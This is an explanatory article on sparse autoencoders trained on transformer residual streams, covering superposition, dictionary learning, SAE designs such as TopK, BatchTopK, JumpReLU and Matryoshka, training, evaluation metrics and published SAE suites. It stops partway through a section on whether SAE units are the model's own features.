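# Sparse autoencoders on transformer residual streams: how they work, what their units represent, and whether to call the units features

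## The residual stream and the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the value of one hidden unit of the autoencoder, and many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a writing system or a bug in code. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's computations in terms people can follow. Researchers disagree about whether the units are the model's own features, candidate features that still need checking, or products of the autoencoder.

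The technique was a response to a difficulty researchers had met when trying to understand networks one neuron at a time. Explaining that difficulty requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

### A running sum

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and gets a vector of d numbers, where d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number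 separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that in the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus an attention term plus an MLP term. With three layers, one token's vector develops like this:

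```
token
  |
embedding table
  |
  x0
  |
  +  <---  layer 1 adds a1 (attention) and m1 (MLP)
  |
  x1 = x0 + a1 + m1
  |
  +  <---  layer 2 adds a2 and m2
  |
  x2 = x0 + a1 + m1 + a2 + m2
  |
  +  <---  layer 3 adds a3 and m3
  |
  x3 = x0 + a1 + m1 + a2 + m2 + a3 + m3
  |
scores for the next token
```

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but carries whatever layer 1 passes to layer 3. The model as a whole is still nonlinear, because each term in the sum is a nonlinear function of the terms before it. An SAE trained on the residual stream takes one of these vectors as input, such as x2 for one token.

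The architecture gives no reason to expect each of the stream's d coordinates to stand for something. Suppose we replace every stream vector x by Rx, where R is any rotation, and adjust the weights to match. A matrix W that takes its input from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and a matrix W that adds its output to the stream becomes RW. Because WRᵀRx = Wx, every block receives what it received before and the model's predictions stay the same, although the coordinates now hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe such a stream as having no privileged basis.

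An MLP neuron is different, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the function is the common ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output is (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A neuron's axis therefore matters to the computation in a way that a stream coordinate's does not, so it is at least sensible to ask what one neuron responds to.

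In trained models, the stream's coordinates are less arbitrary than the theory implies. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. This side effect of training does not make the coordinates meaningful.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers began with neurons because each has a natural axis. Some neurons could be interpreted this way, but others were harder to explain. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle feature common to cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds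 to only one thing is called monosemantic.

Language models have the same problem, and it is probably worse. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this result alongside several similar findings. Neurons with several meanings also make the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

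One approach is to keep the neuron as the unit and describe each of its meanings separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into clusters before writing an explanation. The other approach, which led to SAEs, is to look for better units than neurons.

### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out two hypotheses about what the better units might be, and most later work on SAEs starts from them. Both use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents. Anthropic's researchers admitted on their Transformer Circuits Thread that the word has no agreed definition, but this loose sense is enough to state the hypotheses.

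According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network's activations break down into features that can be understood separately, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ and w₂ and are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, they contribute s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ to the activation. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The network's architecture also favors linear features, because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to retrieve. None of this proves the hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one chooses to call the features.

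Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so the extra features must overlap. The residual stream seems a likely place for this to happen. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, and they can affect later layers only through the stream.

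### How the overlap can be harmless

Five unit arrows spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane can represent five features, even though the plane has only two dimensions. The dot product of an activation with a feature's arrow gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours (the cosine of 72 degrees) and −0.81 for the other two. The false readings for the four absent features are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this interference, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69.

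When two features that are not neighbours are present together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same subtraction then removes both true features and leaves the false one. The pentagon therefore works only when features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present independently 10% of the time, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present 50% of the time, this rises to 81%.

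Small trained networks use this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger versions behaved similarly. Without the final ReLU, the same network never showed superposition, however sparse the features were, because it couldn't filter out the interference.

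A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studies several small models, including Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has d = 512. The typical cosine there is about 0.044, which is close to a right angle. For a tolerance ε, the chance that a random pair's cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance stays below one as long as N is less than exp(dε²/4). With d = 512 and ε = 0.3, this allows roughly 100,000 directions, compared with only 512 at exact right angles. For a fixed ε, the number grows exponentially with d.

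Rarity matters here as it does in the plane. Suppose 100,000 features have random directions in these 512 dimensions and k of them are present, each with strength 1. The dot product for an absent feature should be 0, but its typical error is √(k/512). For k = 5 the error is about 0.1, and a cut-off at 0.5 removes practically all false readings. For k = 50 it is 0.31, and more than 5,000 absent features pass the cut-off. For k = 500 it is about 1, as large as the signal from a feature that is present.

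The mathematics and the toy networks show that superposition is possible and that training can produce it. They don't show that large language models use it to the same extent. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers were still challenging the hypothesis in 2026. Those who accept it have had to deal with the interference that superposition causes. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference in the weights between features a central issue for anyone who wants to describe a model's circuits in general, beyond single examples.

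Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a model with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. But a neuron can also have several meanings for other reasons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a model with one on-off neuron and four kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The group had hoped to avoid the problem by building models without superposition, but when they trained networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. The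 remaining option was to look for the directions in a finished model.

### Sparse dictionary learning

If both hypotheses hold, the search becomes a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. In Cunningham and colleagues' formulation, each activation vector x is a sum a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, where the g's are unknown directions shared by all the vectors, and the a's are coefficients that differ from vector to vector and are nearly all zero. The task is to find the directions, which together are called the dictionary, and the coefficients from a large collection of x's alone.

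*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an older example that breaks the word vector for "apple" into 0.22 of a direction for mobile phones and IT, 0.16 of one for fruit, 0.11 of one for organisms, 0.09 of one for desserts, and a remainder.

Without a sparsity requirement, the task is trivial and the answer useless, since the d coordinate axes already reconstruct every vector perfectly. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of coefficients give the same vector, and sparsity is the reason to prefer one that uses few directions. The problem also assumes that sparse features produced the data, but a dictionary-learning algorithm will return a dictionary even if they didn't.

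The method is older than transformers. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to patches of natural photographs and obtained localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns that excite cells in the early visual cortex. Others later used it on word vectors. Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied it to the residual stream of BERT, a language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers, alternately solving for the coefficients with the dictionary fixed and for the dictionary with the coefficients fixed.

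They had found no clear meaning in single coordinates of the stream, but many of the learned directions had one. At the bottom of the network, the coefficient on one direction was about the same for every use of the word "left", but by layer 4 it nearly separated "left" as a verb from its other uses. A classifier using only this coefficient reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The algorithm had learned this direction without being given any information about verbs, but this was a single hand-picked word, so the result is weak evidence about the typical direction.

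After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried using an autoencoder on the problem. Their interim report is dated 13 December on GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. They made artificial data from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and found that a plain autoencoder with a penalty on its hidden activity recovered the directions almost completely. The results were less clear on the MLP activations of a small language model, where the true directions were unknown and they could not tell whether they had found the right ones.

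In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two Pythia models. They found that automated descriptions fitted the SAE units better than the stream's own coordinates, though the advantage over other methods shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. In October Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions from 8 billion activations of these neurons.

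Bricken and colleagues had tried several of the classic algorithms and chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle that much data. They also worried that the classic methods might be too strong. Finding the sparsest coefficients exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case, and a language model is certainly not solving that problem between one layer and the next. A powerful algorithm might therefore find directions that the model itself cannot use. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP block, so what it can extract in one step should be close to what the model's next layer could extract.

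## How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its input. The network learns nothing useful if it can simply pass the input through, so its designer adds a bottleneck. In an ordinary autoencoder, this is a hidden layer narrower than the input. To reconstruct 512 numbers from 50, the network must learn regularities in the inputs.

An SAE's hidden layer is wider than its input, often 16 times wider. Without another constraint, the SAE could simply copy its input, since 1,024 ReLU units can represent the positive and negative parts of 512 numbers without loss. An SAE therefore limits how many units can be active at once. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of units, of which perhaps 50 or 100 are nonzero on a given token. Different tokens can activate different units, so the dictionary as a whole can cover far more than any one token needs.

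### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version of the design that makes a good starting point. For an activation x with d numbers and an SAE with n units, it is:

```
encoder:   fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)                    for each unit i
decoder:   x̂  = b₀ + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + ... + fₙuₙ
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖u₁‖ + f₂‖u₂‖ + ... + fₙ‖uₙ‖)
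```

Each unit has a vector of encoder weights eᵢ, whose dot product with the activation x measures how far x points along eᵢ. The encoder adds a bias bᵢ to this product and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The result is fᵢ, the unit's value on that token. The decoder multiplies each active unit's decoder direction uᵢ by fᵢ and adds the products to a constant vector b₀. It has no nonlinear step, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires.

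Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for a unit's encoder weights and its decoder direction, partly because the encoder detects what the decoder writes back and partly because this halves the memory needed. Most later SAEs start training with the two equal, then let them change independently. This helps when directions overlap. If two overlapping directions, u₁ and u₂, are the only ones that ever occur, the best detector for u₁ is a vector at right angles to u₂, because u₂ doesn't affect its output. Using u₁ itself as the detector would also pick up u₂.

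The loss is the squared error between the input and its copy, plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the units' values multiplied by a constant λ. A higher λ gives fewer active units and a less accurate copy. The penalty is meant to limit the number of active units, but it uses the sum of their values because that sum has a slope for gradient descent to follow. A small change to the weights usually leaves the number of active units unchanged, so penalizing that number directly would provide no slope.

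The penalty includes the lengths ‖uᵢ‖ because otherwise training could reduce it without making the units' activity any sparser. If training halved every value fᵢ and doubled the length of every decoder direction uᵢ, the products fᵢuᵢ would stay the same, and so would the reconstruction and the set of active units, but the sum of the values would halve. Repeating this could bring the penalty close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction's length at 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each value by the length of its direction, so the halving and doubling cancel.

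### An example in two dimensions

Take an SAE with three units whose decoder directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

```
u₁ = ( 1.0,  0.00)
u₂ = (−0.5,  0.87)
u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = (0, 0)
```

Suppose the activation is exactly u₁. The code (1, 0, 0), meaning a value of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the others, reconstructs it perfectly. So does (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the extra half of each direction cancels out. Every code (1 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0 is exact, so its squared error is zero. The L1 penalty grows with the sum of the values, 1 + 3t, so it is smallest at t = 0, where only one unit is active. For the activation u₁ + u₂, the exact codes are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the penalty is again smallest at t = 0, where two units are active.

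The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that active units get values that are too low. Suppose the activation is a·u₁, so that the true coefficient is a, and only the first unit is active, with value c. The loss is then (a − c)² + λc. Its slope with respect to c is −2(a − c) + λ, which is zero when c = a − λ/2, so the value that minimizes the loss is too low by half the penalty weight. With λ = 0.2 and a = 1, the loss is 0.2 at the exact answer, c = 1, and 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at c = 0.9. The reduction is the same for every coefficient, so weak ones lose the largest fraction of their value. A coefficient of 0.3 loses a third, and one below 0.1 becomes zero. More training doesn't help, because the shrunken value is the one that minimizes the loss.

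The encoder imposes a further limitation. The first unit should have the value 1 on three of the activations built from these directions, namely u₁, u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + u₃. These are the points (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which do not lie on a line. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes e₁ · x + b₁, whose graph over the plane is a flat surface, so if it equals 1 at these three points, it equals 1 everywhere. The unit would then also have the value 1 on u₂, where it should be 0. Therefore, no choice of weights and bias gets all the one-unit and two-unit codes right.

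An encoder can handle the single directions here and still make mistakes on the mixtures. If each unit's encoder weights equal its decoder direction and the biases are zero, then u₁ correctly gives (1, 0, 0). The mixture u₁ + u₂ gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right units at half strength. For u₁ + 0.4u₂, the second unit gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the code is (0.8, 0, 0). This code omits u₂, though the activation holds enough information to recover it.

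O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when there are more sources than dimensions and two or more can be active together. This holds even under conditions where a slower algorithm can recover them all. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means that the SAE learns one quick rule for all inputs, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each. The theorem concerns all possible sparse combinations, so an SAE may still do well on the combinations common in its data.

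One can shrink the gap by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with either a deeper network or an algorithm that searches for the best code for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues found that deeper encoders gave better codes on artificial data and more interpretable units on GPT-2. It is harder to say whether this gives a more accurate picture of the language model, because an interpretable unit could still represent a direction that the model itself cannot use, which was Bricken and colleagues' worry.

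### Changing the constraint

Most later designs keep the decoder and change the rule that determines which units are active. The problem with the plain ReLU appeared in the pentagon example, where subtracting enough to remove the false readings of 0.31 also lowered the true one. In an SAE, the bias does the subtracting, so a single number affects both whether a unit is active and how active it is.

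The table shows what several rules do with the same encoder readings, for four units on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the rule | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.25, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 1.8, 0.3, 0, 0 |

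**TopK** keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought this older idea to language models. The loss is now the squared error alone, so nothing pushes the surviving values down and the shrinkage caused by the penalty is gone. Researchers can also choose the number of active units directly, where before they had to guess a λ, train, count and try again. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU, and its lead grew with the size of the SAE. (What happens to the units when k is badly chosen is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

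TopK's weakness is that it uses k units for every token, however much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary. Their method, **BatchTopK**, pools the activations from a batch of B tokens and keeps the B × k largest, so the average per token is still k. In their SAEs, the number of active units per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which has little information to encode. After training, they replace the selection across the batch with a fixed threshold, so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate this threshold from the smallest activations kept during training.

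BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues assumed that people could interpret its units as easily as TopK's because the two designs are similar, but they did not test this. BatchTopK has since become a common default. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to train all its SAEs.

**JumpReLU** gives each unit its own threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. In the pentagon, any threshold between 0.31 and 1 would remove the false readings and leave the true one at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combines this rule with a penalty on the number of active units. This avoids shrinkage but brings back the missing slope, because a small change to a threshold has no effect on a given batch unless some reading is very close to that threshold.

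The loss averaged over all data does have a slope, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate to train the thresholds. A slight increase in a unit's threshold switches the unit off on the few tokens where it only just fired. This lowers the penalty by λ for each of those tokens and usually makes their reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate both effects from readings within a narrow window around the threshold, and training raises the threshold if the reduction in penalty is larger. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and raters found randomly chosen units from the two about equally interpretable.

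Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK gave lower squared error at every sparsity they tried, but it did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. These margins are small, and neither rule is clearly better. With JumpReLU, researchers again had to find a suitable λ by trial and error. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) removed this need in *Gemma Scope 2* by penalising the squared distance between the number of active units and a chosen target. They also added a penalty on units that fire too often, which eliminated every unit that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

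**Matryoshka** SAEs address a problem that none of these rules fixes, which is that training for sparsity favors activating fewer units. Suppose one unit represents punctuation and another represents commas. On a comma, the SAE could activate both, but it can use one fewer unit if the comma unit's direction includes the punctuation part and the punctuation unit stays inactive. The punctuation unit then fails to activate on commas, even though commas are punctuation. A larger dictionary creates more opportunities for this to happen.

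*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs whose units have a fixed order. Several nested portions of the dictionary, say the first 100 units, the first 1,000 and all 10,000, must each reconstruct the activation on their own, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors. If the punctuation unit is among the first 100 and the comma unit is not, the smallest portion can represent a comma only with the punctuation unit, so that unit has to keep firing on commas. The nesting is separate from the activation rule, which is BatchTopK in the paper's Gemma 2 2B SAEs.

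The design made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design substantially reduced these faults on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but did not remove them.

 

### Training one

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the vector at the chosen layer for every token. The language model's weights stay fixed and don't enter the basic loss. They then train the SAE on these vectors in batches of a few thousand. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used a billion tokens for each SAE, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4.

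The vectors need rescaling before training because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude from layer to layer. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the L1 penalty only by 10, so the same λ becomes ten times weaker relative to the error. McDougall and colleagues divide all the vectors at a layer by one constant, so that their average squared length is 1, and build the constant back into the SAE's weights afterwards. Gao and colleagues rescale each vector separately to length 1, which discards any information in the length. Even after division by a constant, a few vectors are so long that they would dominate the squared error. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team filters out these vectors, which it found most often at the first token of a text.

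The ratio of SAE units to input dimensions is the expansion factor. Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison used a factor of 2, and 16 is now common. Each unit has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per input dimension, so an SAE with 65,536 units on a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 540 million weights. SAEs of this size for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would have about 19 billion weights in total, more than twice as many as the language model itself. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error when the number of active units was held constant.

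Some of this compute can be wasted on dead units, which never activate. A unit that is off on every token contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error provides no gradient to improve it, and it tends to stay off. A unit is usually counted as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 10 million tokens. By that standard, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of units were dead in an SAE with 1 million units, 35% in one with 4 million, and 65% in one with 34 million, which left about 12 million working units in the largest.

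Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead units new starting weights. Gao and colleagues, who saw up to 90% of units die without precautions, combined two other remedies. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so that each unit at first detects the same direction it writes. They also added a small extra loss that trains the dead units to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed, which gives the dead units a gradient again. Only 7% of the 16 million units in their largest SAE were dead. *Qwen-Scope* used the same extra loss and reports a negligible number of dead units in almost all of its SAEs.

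### Measuring the result

Three measurements appear in nearly every paper on SAEs. **L0** is the average number of units active on a token. **Variance explained** measures the accuracy of the copy. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

```
variance explained = 1 − (total ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total ‖x − average x‖²)
```

The fraction of variance explained is 0 when the SAE's reconstruction is no better than using the average activation, and 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with an L0 below 300.

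The third measurement shows whether the copy still works inside the language model. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, and run the remaining layers. If the model's average loss in predicting the next token rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the **spliced-in loss** is 2.6 and the increase, often called the delta loss, is 0.1. Some papers convert this into the percentage of the loss increase from replacing x with zeros that is avoided by using x̂ instead. Gao and colleagues advise against this for the residual stream because zeroing the stream raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE gets a high percentage.

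An SAE can score well on variance explained but poorly on the spliced-in loss, because squared error weights all directions equally, while the model may depend heavily on a small component that the SAE has missed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that raising L0 from 80 to 160 in their SAEs had little effect on variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. Some researchers therefore also penalise changes in the model's output during training, as McDougall and colleagues do in a short final stage for a few of their SAEs.

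None of the three metrics shows whether the units mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit, by having a unit for every possible vector. It would have the best achievable L0 and no reconstruction error, but would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

### What is particular to the residual stream

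An SAE can also work on the output of a single MLP or attention block. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute. They also hoped it would help with features spread over several layers, since the stream at any point contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

A poor reconstruction of the residual stream damages everything the model has computed for a token so far, whereas a poor reconstruction of one MLP's output damages only one term in the sum. This may be why McDougall and colleagues consistently measured a larger delta loss for residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 than for SAEs on the blocks, although variance explained was about the same. In He and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, however, those on attention outputs performed worst.

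Researchers must also choose a layer. Templeton and colleagues used one in the middle of the model, where they expected abstract features. Gao and colleagues used one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, looking for a layer that had many features but was not yet specialized for predicting the next token. Depth also affects the quality of the reconstruction. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructions preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and gradually better after that.

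Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which doesn't show how units at layer 10 correspond to units at layer 11. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, a single dictionary might work for all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training one SAE on the vectors from every layer, mainly using Pythia models. They expected a unit to switch on at some layer and stay on in all later layers.

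Many units were active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer varied from token to token. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over the layers, and found that the variance was about 100 times greater across many tokens than within one. Units spanned more layers in larger models, where the vectors at neighbouring layers are also more alike. The overall pattern remained much the same when they used a learned linear map to align the layers before encoding. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise mainly from layers representing the same information in slightly different coordinate systems.

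The result casts some doubt on the idea that the stream carries a feature unchanged from one layer to the next, but doesn't refute it. The SAE kept only the 32 largest readings at each layer, so a unit can drop out because others have grown stronger, even if its own direction is still present in the stream. Training the shared dictionary on all the layers takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE for each one.

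The additive structure of the stream also makes it possible to change one unit without accepting the errors of the whole reconstruction. Any activation equals the SAE's copy plus an error, x = x̂ + error. To change unit i from its value fᵢ to a new value f′ᵢ, Cunningham and colleagues add only the difference:

```
x′ = x + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) uᵢ
```

Adding (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)uᵢ to x changes unit i's contribution but leaves the reconstruction error and the other units' contributions unchanged. If an edited reconstruction replaced x instead, any change in the model's behaviour could come from either the edit or what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Setting f′ᵢ to zero removes the unit's contribution, though not necessarily all of the corresponding feature. If shrinkage has reduced a true coefficient of 1 to 0.9, subtracting 0.9uᵢ leaves 0.1uᵢ in the error. Steering often uses a simpler edit, x′ = x + αuᵢ, which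 needs only the decoder direction uᵢ and a strength α.

### Open suites

Few research groups have the resources to train SAEs for every layer of a large model, so much SAE research relies on published collections. OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 Small along with Gao and colleagues' paper. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models, and then with Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The table lists the main suites. The details of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope come from a comparison by He and colleagues, whose own suite is in the last row.

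| Suite | Language models | Activations covered | Units per SAE | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 32K or 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K or 256K at every layer; up to 1M at four layers | JumpReLU, L0 from 10 to 150 |
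| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK, k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream; also attention and MLP outputs for 1.7B and 4B | 16K or 65K | JumpReLU, L0 of 80 or 160 |

*Qwen-Scope* has 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers, with about 37 million units in total. Six of its seven models are base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. A separate suite by He and colleagues uses the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 because these are closer to what people use. They trained their SAEs on a public dataset so that others could repeat the work. The suite covers only the first nine layers of the 8B model, and when they described it in June 2026, they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

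Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training and includes a version of each SAE for the instruction-tuned models. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, and crosscoders, whose units can each contribute to the reconstruction of several layers. For some settings, it includes several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, so researchers can check whether a unit appears in more than one of them.

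Suites like these let researchers study SAE units without training their own SAEs. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, searched existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for units that were more active on more story-like text. They found 1,211 in Llama, about 0.1% of the total. Switching these off made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for more story-like text. Switching off the same number of random units did not produce this pattern.

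## The view that the units are the model's features

The boldest view of SAEs is that their units are parts of the language model. On this view, the autoencoder finds features that the model uses whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder on it. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a dictionary in which each of the model's unknown "ground truth network features" has a unit with nearly the same direction.

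There is a mathematical reason to think this could work. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most k of the model's directions. If two different such sums gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Each activation then has only one code with k or fewer directions, so any method that finds such a code has found the right one. Randomly chosen directions in 512 dimensions meet this condition for every k up to 256, however many directions there are. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to prove that sparse coding can recover individual variables from polysemantic representations.

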